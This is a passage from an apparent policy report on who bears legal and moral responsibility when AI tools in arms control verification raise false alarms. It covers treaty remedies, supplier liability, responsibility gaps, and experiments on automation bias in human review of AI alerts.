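Ten years later, the Commission adopted similar rules for bodies such as the IAEA. They rest on less practice, and lawyers dispute more of them. The Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) makes an organisation responsible for its organs and its agents. An agent is anyone the organisation has charged with carrying out, or helping to carry out, one of its functions. A contractor who labels surveillance images for inspectors could well qualify.

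An organisation that commits a wrongful act owes full reparation for material and moral damage. Where money cannot repair the harm, it may have to acknowledge the breach, express regret or apologise, though not in a humiliating way. Article 39 also takes account of the injured state's own contribution to the harm, so a state that refused for months to answer a simple question about a flagged site could receive less reparation.

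The accused state again has to identify a broken rule. It could cite the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), which requires the Agency to avoid undue interference in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, protect commercial secrets and ask only for the minimum information it needs. One unnecessary inspection after a false alarm would hardly break these rules, but repeated interruptions at a fuel plant might, if they resulted from an AI model that the Agency knew to be faulty.

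If the state or the Agency claims against the other for damage that results from implementing safeguards, paragraph 17 requires them to settle the claim in accordance with international law. The paragraph does not cover damage from nuclear incidents. It sets no standard of care or limit on compensation, and it names no court.

Concluded agreements can be equally brief. Article 17 of East Germany's agreement, published in the country's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), covers claims between the country and the Agency. A company that lost a contract because of a mistaken inspection would have to persuade its government to claim on its behalf. Paragraph 15 of the model also allows a member state to recover extraordinary expenses incurred at the Agency's specific request, but only if the Agency agreed in advance.

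Paragraph 22 lets a state take a dispute about the meaning or application of its agreement to binding arbitration, normally before three arbitrators. A state could, for example, seek arbitration over two weeks of lost production. But the paragraph excludes disputes about a finding by the Board of Governors, under paragraph 19, that the Agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. That finding sends the state's case to the Security Council.

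The exclusion is reasonable because without it, a state with a secret weapons programme could spend years in arbitration while it finished the bomb. But it also leaves an innocent state with no tribunal for the worst harm that a faulty alert could help to cause. That state can ask the Board to discuss its objections and take part in the discussion, but the Board still decides whether its own finding stands.

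National courts offer little more. Under its 1959 agreement on privileges and immunities, the Agency is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity, and its staff are immune for their official acts. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court narrowed the protection available in American courts, holding that a 1945 statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments enjoy, which does not cover commercial activities. Judging a nuclear declaration is far from commercial, so that exception probably would not apply. Nobody can sue the Agency at the International Court of Justice either, because it hears contentious cases only between states.

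Inspectors could not work without immunity, even though it can look like a privilege for careless officials. An inspector who could face trial in the country under inspection would have a strong reason to report no violations. In 2025, after the Board's vote and the Israeli attack, the Iranian newspaper *Kayhan* called for Director General Rafael Grossi to be tried and executed.

The verification organisation itself has to divide responsibility. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) makes the future organisation's Director-General responsible to its member states for how the technical staff work and for the activities of every inspection team. The staff may not take instructions from any government. They must also report on the performance of the International Data Centre and give any member, on request, the techniques it uses to process and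 analyse data.

An accused state could use that right to the techniques to run the same program on the same signals and check whether it finds the same event. No state has such a right to a rival's satellite software. The treaty also makes each state responsible for its own use of the monitoring data, but the provisions this clause refers to deal mainly with confidentiality, so it probably does not create liability for false accusations.

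### What remains of the supplier's liability

The accused state has no contract with the company that built the software. The agency does, but software suppliers commonly limit their liability to some multiple of the fees. If a contract capped liability at the price of a $2 million licence, the agency could recover at most $2 million, even if the bad alert had caused a treaty to collapse. The agency must also show that the program failed to meet the terms of the contract. If those terms required 95% accuracy on a standard set of images, a program could meet them and still mistake a crane for a launcher.

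Product liability, which lets people claim against a manufacturer without a contract, is poorly suited to arms control verification. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive expressly includes software and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individual people, for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, so a foreign ministry could not use it to claim for damage to its reputation.

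American law gives military suppliers a further defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a drowned Marine helicopter pilot sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The warning condition is sensible because it rewards suppliers for admitting weaknesses. A similar rule for monitoring software would protect a developer who had told the agency that the program performed badly on snow.

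Secrecy can prevent a court from deciding who was responsible. In 1991, the US Navy cancelled its contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and blamed the two manufacturers. The companies replied that the government had withheld what it already knew about stealth technology. The courts could not examine that defence without risking military secrets, and in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides in the position they were in when the lawsuit began. A dispute about an AI program that analyses satellite images could easily end the same way, since the training images, error rates and alert may be secret.

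If the agency wrote the software itself, there is no supplier to sue. In practice, an outside developer answers almost only to its customer, mostly through the risk of losing the next contract.

### Would a false alarm count as abuse?

Two treaties provide penalties for a state that misuses its right to call for an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council would have to approve a request. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, reproduced in FAS's *Article IV*, the Council would have to consider penalties, but not impose them, if it rejected a request as frivolous or abusive or stopped an inspection for that reason. It could make the requesting state pay for the preparations, and could suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

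The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder rule. A member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member state. Article IX requires members to refrain from unfounded requests, and three-quarters of the Executive Council can block a request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If the Council later concludes that a state abused the right, it must examine whether that state should bear any of the costs. Nobody knows how strictly the Council would apply the rule, because no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

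Neither treaty defines abuse. In ordinary use, a request is abusive if the state has an improper purpose, such as spying on a military base, and frivolous if it has no serious basis. A request made in honest reliance on a faulty alert would normally be neither. Inspections exist to settle doubts, and some doubts will turn out to be groundless. If states had to pay whenever an inspection found nothing, they would request one only when they were already certain and had little need for it.

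But honesty alone should not be enough to make a request serious. Consider three requests after a small earthquake:

- A government waits for the analysts' reviewed bulletin, which still lists the event, and its own seismologists can't explain the signals. This request is reasonable even if inspectors find nothing.
- A government relies on the first automatic list, although it knows that about half the entries on such lists have no match in the reviewed bulletin, and that the bulletin is due the next day. The Council could fairly call this frivolous.
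- A government lowers its program's alert threshold for one rival, collects the extra alerts and requests an inspection of a missile base that it has long wanted to see. This is abuse, even though the program really did raise every alert.

In each case the Council would have to ask what the requesting state knew about the alert and how it checked it. The test-ban treaty would help a little, because an inspection request must be based on information from the international stations, national technical means or both. The accused state could join the Council's discussion without a vote. After an inspection it would have 48 hours to comment on the draft report, and the Director-General would have to attach its comments.

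Both treaties attach their penalties to requests for inspections. A government that follows the procedure therefore risks a fine and a suspension, while one that makes the same accusation at a press conference faces no specified penalty. This could discourage governments from taking the more careful course. The test-ban treaty also contains a general duty not to abuse the right of verification. The Council could consider a complaint under that duty, but it would first have to decide that a press conference was an exercise of the right. The IAEA's Statute has no specific penalty for a member that gives the Agency a bad tip.

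### Can an alert leave nobody to blame?

The law may hold a state responsible without finding that anyone deserves blame, and philosophers have asked whether automated systems make that outcome more common. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, it is fair to blame someone for a machine's behaviour only if that person knew enough about it and could control it. A learning machine derives its rules from data and may change them while it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. If it then causes harm, nobody meets the conditions for blame.

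This argument fits verification software less well than it first appears to. NET-VISA, the seismic program, came closest to fitting it when it recalculated its priors every week, but its developers have since given it long-term ones. An image classifier usually stays fixed between updates. Its developer can't predict which crane it will mistake for a launcher, but can measure how often it makes such mistakes. Similarly, doctors can't tell in advance which healthy patient will test positive on a blood test, but they would still have to answer for operating based on one positive result.

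The responsibility gap is more serious when nobody knows the program's error rate. No agency has hundreds of confirmed violations to test a program on, and a clever cheat will try something that is not in the training data. But people can still know that they lack a reliable error rate, so an official who treats an untested score as proof has made an ordinary human mistake.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people had treated several distinct problems as one. They distinguished four responsibility gaps, all of which can appear in the launcher case.

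| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | The engineer, the analyst and the minister all took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | Asked why the vehicle was a launcher, the analyst can only point to the score |
| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from officials | The minister can't tell parliament how the agency found the vehicle |
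| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm | The engineer doesn't know that a government will use the count to accuse another |

Distinguishing between the responsibility gaps is useful because they need different treatment. A contract can specify for the engineer what the count is for, and an agency can require the analyst to write down reasons besides the score. Neither measure makes anyone guilty if everyone took reasonable care, nor should it, because some accusations will be wrong even when everyone does a good job.

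An older problem probably explains more of the trouble with alerts. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. Suppose an image specialist is 90% sure that the vehicle is a launcher, a second specialist is 90% sure that the program has not counted it twice, and a lawyer is 90% sure that the reporting deadline has passed. The accusation needs all three to be right. If their errors are unrelated, the chance of that is

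0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. Everyone reported honestly, but a minister who heard "90%" three times may feel surer than any of them. Nobody made a mistake that an investigator could point to. The organisation simply gave no one the job of multiplying the numbers.

Even when someone is blamed, it may be the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where the plant's operators took much of the blame although the control room's instruments had misled them.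 An analyst who clicks "confirm" on an alert is in a similar position.

A government could also blame the software. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article about AI advice on nuclear targeting, asks whether responsibility might fall on the AI system itself, as well as on operators or developers, and argues that people must remain accountable for the final decision. The same surely holds for verification, because a government can't question a program before a committee or make it pay compensation, and deleting the program may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

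Critics of the responsibility gap reply that someone chose to use the machine. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders can be responsible for the harm an autonomous weapon does, because they have control over whether it inflicts that harm. The argument is stronger for alerts, because an alert does nothing until a person acts on it, while a weapon may fire before anyone can stop it. A government that relies on a tool it knows to be fallible has accepted the risk of error and can't reasonably complain about the errors that result.

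This reply settles who has to answer, but not who deserves blame, and it assumes that the decision-maker knew about the tool. A minister may receive a three-page briefing that doesn't mention it. The minister's predecessor may have bought the tool, and the agency may have changed the tool's threshold last spring. Ministers can be politically responsible for a risk they don't know about, but blaming them personally requires showing that they knew of it or should have asked. A government that wants its ministers to take responsibility for the risk therefore has to make sure someone tells them what it is.

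### The tenth launcher again

The earlier example involved a base with nine declared launchers. If the apparent tenth was actually a crane, and the minister has already publicly accused the other side, the mistake could have happened in at least three ways.

In one version, the developer trained the program on images of green, wooded bases, but this base is in a desert, where a low sun casts long, hard shadows. The developer didn't know where the agency would use the program, and the agency hadn't asked what the training images showed. Sharing this information could have prevented the mistake, and so could a test. If the agency had run the program on 300 desert images without launchers and got no false alarms, it could have been 95% confident that the false-alarm rate on such images was below 1%.

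Most of the responsibility depends on what the agency asked and what the developer disclosed. If the agency asked and the developer hid the problem, the developer is mainly at fault. If the developer disclosed it and the agency went ahead, the agency is mainly at fault. If neither raised it, both failed, but the agency's failure is worse because it decided where to use the tool.

In the next version of the case, the program had worked well on desert bases, but the analyst did not open last month's images, which would have shown the same crane lifting a roof onto the shed. The analyst may have been careless, but an investigator should ask how many alerts there were before anyone punishes the analyst. An analyst with 20 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 24 minutes for each and no good excuse for skipping the images. With 120 alerts, the analyst has four minutes for each. If a proper check takes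 ten minutes, the agency did not give its staff enough time to check every alert, and the analyst is in Elish's crumple zone.

In the last version, the program and the analyst did as well as anyone could expect. The assessment identified the vehicle as a probable launcher, with moderate confidence, and mentioned that it might be construction equipment. The minister told reporters that the government had proof. The engineer had no control over that statement, and the software is almost irrelevant, but the head of intelligence heard the statement and knew that it overstated the evidence.

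| What went wrong | Person | Knowledge | Control | Duty to act | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No desert images | Developer's project lead | What the training images covered | Training data and documentation | Disclose the missing terrain | The agency, under the contract |
| | Head of the agency | Where the program would run | Whether to use it there | Test it on local images first | The minister and the legislature's oversight committee |
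| Skipped check | Analyst | That nobody had opened the older images | The check itself | Do it, or record that it was not done | A supervisor |
| | Supervisor | How many alerts each analyst had | Workload, and the rule for passing on alerts | Allow time for checks and hold back unchecked alerts | The head of the agency |
| Dropped caveats | Minister | What the assessment said about doubt | The wording of the accusation | Pass on the doubt | Parliament and voters |
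| | Head of intelligence | That the speech overstated the assessment | Whether to object | Correct the minister, and inform the committee if that fails | The head of government and the committee |

The three versions are identical under the law of state responsibility. If the accusing state has suspended its data exchange, it has breached the treaty in each of them, and it makes no difference to the accused state whether an engineer, an analyst or a minister was at fault. The differences matter inside the accusing government, which has to prevent the next mistake. If it fires the analyst in the desert case, for example, it will still have a program whose training data included no deserts.

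Nobody in the table answers directly to the accused state, which suffers most of the harm. That state can seek redress only from the accusing state as a whole, and there may be no court that can hear the case.

### Proposals for sharing the responsibility

Holding the state that uses the AI strictly responsible would help the accused state most. The accused state would only have to show that the accusation was false and had caused it harm, not that anyone had been careless. The accuser could recover its losses from the developer if their contract allowed it. Lawyers often defend such rules by arguing that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should pay for it. In verification, that is usually the accusing government, because it can delay the accusation, order another image or question the other side privately.

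A rule that punished governments for every mistaken doubt could keep them silent about real violations and would favour cheats, who are hard to catch with certainty. The rule should therefore apply only to public accusations and to measures that would otherwise be unlawful, and exempt private questions, requests for clarification and inspection requests with a serious basis. The existing rule on countermeasures already largely holds governments responsible for such measures when they act on a mistaken accusation.

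If a state made a mistaken public accusation, requiring it to acknowledge the error and pay for the investigation would be a modest rule, though governments are more reluctant to apologise than to pay. States would still have to accept the rule by treaty, and they would need someone to decide whether an accusation was false, which remains unsettled in the Vela case after more than 45 years.

A second proposal would make a named official responsible for each step in the chain. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) suggests something similar for AI that supports military decisions. A national directive would assign clear levels of responsibility for each system, from development and testing to use in the field, and give developers, suppliers and users shared definitions. The study adds that governments could publish such rules to build confidence. If they did,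 an accused state would at least know which office to question.

Since 2014, the British government has given each of its major projects a senior responsible owner, whom parliamentary committees can question about the project's progress. In arms control verification, a similar system might name one person responsible for the training data behind an alert, one for the threshold, one for the human review and one for the written assessment.

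Such a list can also create scapegoats if it names people who lack the power to refuse, such as a supervisor who can't turn away alerts when analysts have no time to check them. Every named official should be able to stop the process at their step, and the agency should record when one of them tried to. The list should also name one person who is responsible for the whole conclusion. Otherwise nobody will have to defend the accusation, even if four officials can each defend their own step, as the three specialists with their 90% could.

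Developers could also have a duty to disclose their software's limits. A useful disclosure would list the terrain, seasons and sensors in the training data, the error rates for each, the default threshold, and what changed in the latest version. In-house teams should have to provide the same information, because colleagues can also forget to share it. Disclosure costs little compared with building the software, and *Boyle* shows how the law can reward it.

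Disclosure would have prevented the desert mistake but not the other two. A developer can also use it to shed responsibility, by mentioning the desert limitation deep in a long manual and doing nothing more. The agency should therefore have to sign a statement that lists the limits affecting its own use and sets out what it will do about each one. It should also tell the developer what an alert can lead to, because an engineer who thinks the program counts lorries for a transport survey will set a different threshold for alerts.

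The three proposals are compatible, and a government would do best to adopt them together. The accused state could then question the accusing state, the legislature could question the named officials, and the agency could question its developer. A government that adopted only one would probably do best to name the officials, because it could do that without a treaty and without waiting for its rivals. Strict responsibility needs other states' agreement, and a developer's disclosure is of little use until someone in the agency is assigned to read it.

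## Human review: what rules require and what reviewers do

A government that names an official for each step in the chain will have to name one for human review. Nobody is likely to object to that appointment, since almost every set of principles on governmental or military AI calls for human oversight. But most of these principles were written with weapons in mind, and experiments show that a person can look at every alert and still add very little.

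### Rules written mainly for weapons

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that people keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents. These four are among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. A second resolution, which arranged informal talks in Geneva on military AI, passed by 167 votes to 5. Neither resolution binds states, and both deal with armed forces rather than treaty verification.

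By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States launched in 2023. One provision, described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate independent checking. The provision may reach some verification work, since an image analyst in a defence ministry arguably uses military AI, but it is a promise about training that nobody enforces. A draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons also mentions automation bias. Those talks set 2028 as the target for an accord in November 2026 but left open whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

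American rules changed on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its addressees include the Secretaries of State, War and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, who all have a part in the yearly compliance report. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that agencies must adopt AI faster and that their systems must be controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) adds that commanders and agency heads are accountable for complying with the rules on Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but this does not protect a foreign state facing a false accusation.

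The memorandum also replaced President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The old guidance came closer to covering compliance findings because it barred agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. With such a warning, a Secretary of State would at least have known that no analyst had checked the tenth launcher.

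Two Pentagon rules require human involvement, but not in reviewing alerts. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Trump has ordered an update, but even an updated directive on weapons is unlikely to cover alerts, because an alert uses no force. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the other rule, which took effect on 8 September 2026 and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical code. If a Pentagon team used AI to help write its launcher-detection program, somebody might have to approve the code, but not the alerts the finished program raises.

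The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements. Once Article 14 applies, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. If a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But the Act exempts systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and this exemption would cover most national treaty monitoring. The Act's list of high-risk uses also omits nuclear safeguards, so Article 14 probably does not apply to Euratom's video review tool.

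In 2022, the heads of UN-system organisations, including the IAEA, endorsed ten ethical principles for their own use of AI. The principles require human oversight and keep responsibility with people, but do not specify how thorough a review must be.

The firmest requirement for human review in verification is much older than any of these. The test-ban treaty's 1996 protocol requires human analysis at the International Data Centre, and member states can see from the Centre's lists how much the analysts change.

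### Controlling a launch and reviewing an alert

A person who controls a nuclear launch needs the power to stop it, because nobody can call back a missile in flight and an officer may have only minutes to decide. In verification, a government usually has days or months to check a compliance alert, and a person already makes the compliance judgement, so a rule that "a human must decide" would change almost nothing.

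The person who decides whether to confirm a compliance alert may rely entirely on the software, so rules for these alerts have to address the quality of the review. A review is useful only if the reviewer is more likely to confirm a real violation than a false alarm, and an agency can measure that.

### Blue boxes and cooling towers

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has run some of the experiments closest to safeguards work. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes five of them, with 1,435 online participants in total after the researchers removed people who had answered carelessly or at random.

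Each participant looked at 120 cloudy grey images, each containing ten letters, and had to decide whether there was a T with a centred crossbar. In 72 of the images, one letter was a T. All the other letters had an off-centre crossbar, and the researchers called these Ls.

In the first experiment, 37 people worked without help. They answered 80% of the images correctly, found about 74% of the Ts, and took about five seconds per image. In the other four experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T. There was no model. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, so that they could control how often the boxes were wrong and in what way:

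- In a false alarm, the image had no T and the box marked an L.
- In a miss, the image had a T but no box.
- In a combined error, the box marked an L while the T was somewhere else.

The second experiment had 208 participants in six groups, and the share of images with correct boxes ranged from 50% to 95% across the groups. More accurate boxes made people faster and more accurate overall. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, an earlier account of Sandia's work by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports that even boxes that were right only half the time helped.

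When no box marked the T, people found it less often than those who had worked without any boxes. In every group, participants gave the right answer for fewer than 70% of the images in which the T had no box or the box was in the wrong place. They seem to have assumed that an image without a box contained no T.

False alarms were easier to catch, because a participant only had to look closely at one letter. People with poor boxes caught nearly all of them. People whose boxes were 95% accurate caught significantly fewer than people whose boxes were 50% accurate, which suggests that they had stopped checking. But each person in the 95% group saw only two false alarms, so that result rests on about 70 answers. In the third experiment, with 587 participants, people again noticed fewer errors as accuracy rose, but the decline was not statistically significant. The evidence that people overlook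 a program's misses is much stronger than this evidence about false alarms.

The researchers also asked participants how accurate they thought the boxes were. In the group whose boxes were right half the time, participants who overestimated the boxes' accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the wrongly marked images, compared with 85% for those who estimated it accurately. The comparison was exploratory and covered one small group, but it suggests that an agency should tell its reviewers the software's error rate.

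Warnings were less useful. In the fifth experiment, telling some participants to watch for one kind of error had very little effect, according to *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. The two results may be compatible, because a bias repeats and someone who knows about it can learn to correct for it, whereas the errors in Sandia's experiment were scattered and the warning didn't indicate where to look.

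Inspectors' work differs from that of online volunteers searching for Ts, so Sandia also tried a task with photographs of real structures. Participants looked for the curved cooling towers of power stations among smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. The marks were right 80% of the time. Novices did worse with a wrong mark than with no mark. A small group of Sandia's own nuclear fuel cycle experts benefited from correct marks and did no worse with wrong ones.

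This is encouraging, but the group was small and the experts knew what a cooling tower looks like. Gastelum and colleagues point out that safeguards staff sometimes have to judge unfamiliar equipment, and may then behave more like novices. Sandia's researchers also differ somewhat on how well the letter task predicts safeguards work. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues conclude in the project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, that the letter task has similar implications to the cooling-tower task when experts do the cooling-tower task. In *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022) found different patterns in the two tasks and recommended testing such software in the setting where people will use it.

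Real reviews are harder than the experiments in at least two ways. Sandia put a T in 60% of its images, while real violations are rare, and people miss rare things more often. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites a laboratory study in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one in 100. The program's errors in Sandia's experiments were also unrelated to how hard the images were, because the researchers had matched the images for difficulty. A real program is more likely to fail on images that people also find hard. Inspectors do have some advantages over the people in the experiments, including more than five seconds to decide, colleagues, earlier images and a career to protect.

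Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to set safeguards software to miss fewer targets, even if it raises more false alarms, because people can correct false alarms more easily than missed targets. This is good advice for surveillance video, where an inspector can often dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but it is more doubtful for satellite images, where an experienced analyst may also mistake a crane for a launcher.

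### Advice about enemy aircraft

A reviewer who cannot judge the image may defer to the software. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw ten aircraft with some or all of their features obscured, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then got advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training.

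Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the chance of switching was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% for the moderately familiar, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more trusting of it, which is a concern for an agency that plans to prepare its reviewers with a one-day course.

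But the participants were bad at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft correctly, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, and the switching rate includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The study is better evidence about who defers to AI than about how much harm deferring does.

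In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country study. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately, which the researchers tentatively attribute to military education and training with AI. The timing may also matter, because the public had answered at least 22 months earlier, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also students, so the result may not apply to analysts with ten years' experience of satellite images.

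Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, an error in the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the operators' organisation had made a habit of accepting the automated settings. An agency that trained its reviewers only to distrust software could make them more likely to reject correct advice, as the *Vincennes* crew did.

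All of these experiments used either marks on a picture or a short recommendation. A language model can give a reviewer several fluent paragraphs supporting a wrong answer, which may be harder to reject than a blue box on a picture.

### Looking before the marks appear

For decades, software has highlighted suspicious areas on mammograms, and radiologists have decided whether they might be cancer. As in verification, real cases are rare, typically fewer than one mammogram in 100. Specialists miss some of them even without software. In one study that Kunar describes, researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's normal work, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time.

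Kunar tested whether it matters when the software's marks appear. Students with no medical training looked for cancers that Kunar had digitally transferred onto healthy mammograms. In one condition, the marks appeared with the image. In the other, participants searched the image before seeing the marks. Searching first reduced missed cancers overall without increasing false alarms. Kunar's explanation is that bright marks attract attention at once, so they influence the reader's first judgement unless the reader has already made one.

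In another experiment, Kunar let 20 students choose whether to see the marks after their own search. The students asked for the marks in 34% of cases. If an agency leaves part of a review optional, its staff may well skip that part most of the time.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found a similar effect in a very different task, judging whether defendants were guilty with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

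Kunar also discusses a possible drawback of searching before seeing the software's marks. An eye-tracking study found that people examined less of the image when they knew the marks would follow, perhaps because they relied on the software to catch what they missed. The net effect in Kunar's experiment was still positive. An agency could reduce the problem by having reviewers record their first answer, which would make a careless search visible.

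### What a reviewer adds to 105 alerts

In the earlier invented example, a program examined 10,000 cases and raised 105 alerts, of which about five were real violations. Suppose that a reviewer examines each alert independently, confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones:

real violations confirmed = 0.90 × 4.75 = 4.3

false alarms confirmed = 0.05 × 100 = 5

The reviewer forwards about nine alerts, and 46% of them are real. Only 4.5% of the alerts were real before the review, so the review raised the share of real alerts about tenfold.

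Now suppose the reviewer has too little time and accepts a share s of the alerts without looking. The reviewer then confirms s + (1 − s) × 0.90 of the real alerts and s + (1 − s) × 0.05 of the false ones.

| Alerts accepted unseen | Alerts passed on | Real violations among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4.3 | 46% |
| 10% | 19 | 4.3 | 23% |
| 25% | 33 | 4.4 | 13% |
| 50% | 57 | 4.5 | 8% |
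| All | 105 | 4.75 | 4.5% |

A reviewer who skips one alert in ten loses half the benefit of review, because false alarms are so numerous that even a small share of them outnumbers the real violations. A minister who knows only that "an analyst confirmed it" cannot tell which row the alert came from, so the chance that it is real could be anywhere from 4.5% to 46%.

Lazier reviewers forward slightly more real violations, so an agency that judged reviewers only by the violations they missed would rate the laziest one highest.

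After too many false alarms, a tired reviewer may instead dismiss alerts without looking at them. If the reviewer dismisses half this way and checks the other half properly, about 46% of the alerts passed on are real, the same as for the fully careful reviewer. But this reviewer passes on only 2.1 of the 4.75 real violations, which a check of the confirmed alerts alone would not reveal.

Even careful reviewers can do badly if their errors are not independent of the program's. Suppose 20 of the 100 false alarms are cranes that also look like launchers to people, and the reviewer confirms 60% of those. The reviewer passes on 12 cranes, four other false alarms and 4.3 real violations, so only 21% of the alerts passed on are real. An image from another angle or from last month would probably help, though looking at the same image for longer might not.

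Reviewers may also catch fewer than the 90% of real violations assumed in these calculations. People in the prevalence study that Kunar cites missed more than 10% of targets when targets appeared in a tenth of the images, and real violations are rarer than that, at about one in 22 alerts.

### Does oversight excuse bad software?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the protection policymakers expect from human oversight. Because policymakers assume that people can, Green argued, rules that require this oversight create a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and make vendors and officials less accountable for the harm it causes.

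In the launcher case, the second flaw could arise when a minister wants to buy a program that nobody has tested on desert bases. The agency's lawyers object, and the minister replies that an analyst will check every alert. The purchase goes ahead because of this review, which nobody has tested either. If the review fails, the analyst may well get the blame.

Green would reverse the order. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. For secret monitoring software, a legislature's intelligence committee could give that approval.

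One reply to Green is that some people do review software's output well. Sandia's experts were not misled by wrong marks on cooling towers, and the two analysts who tested the seismic program NET-VISA rejected about 60% of the events it proposed. Those analysts knew they were taking part in a test, but correcting software's output is also their daily work, and the Centre's bulletins show that they change a great deal. Another reply is that an image analyst can order another picture, while much of the evidence against human oversight comes from tasks where the official has no way to look up the answer, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

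Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that a person in an automated process may be there to slow it down, explain decisions or take responsibility, as well as to correct errors, and that lawmakers should decide which of these roles they want. Delay can be valuable in arms control. For example, a two-day review would give a government that was about to act on the first automatic list of seismic events time to receive the analysts' bulletin.

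The weakest reply to Green is that a poor reviewer is better than none, since even the one who accepts half the alerts unseen raises the share of real ones from 4.5% to 8%. Green objects that governments adopt tools they would have rejected without human review, so using the tool with a poor reviewer should be compared with not using it at all. A government that would never have acted on a list of 105 mostly false alerts might act on a list of 57 that an analyst had "confirmed".

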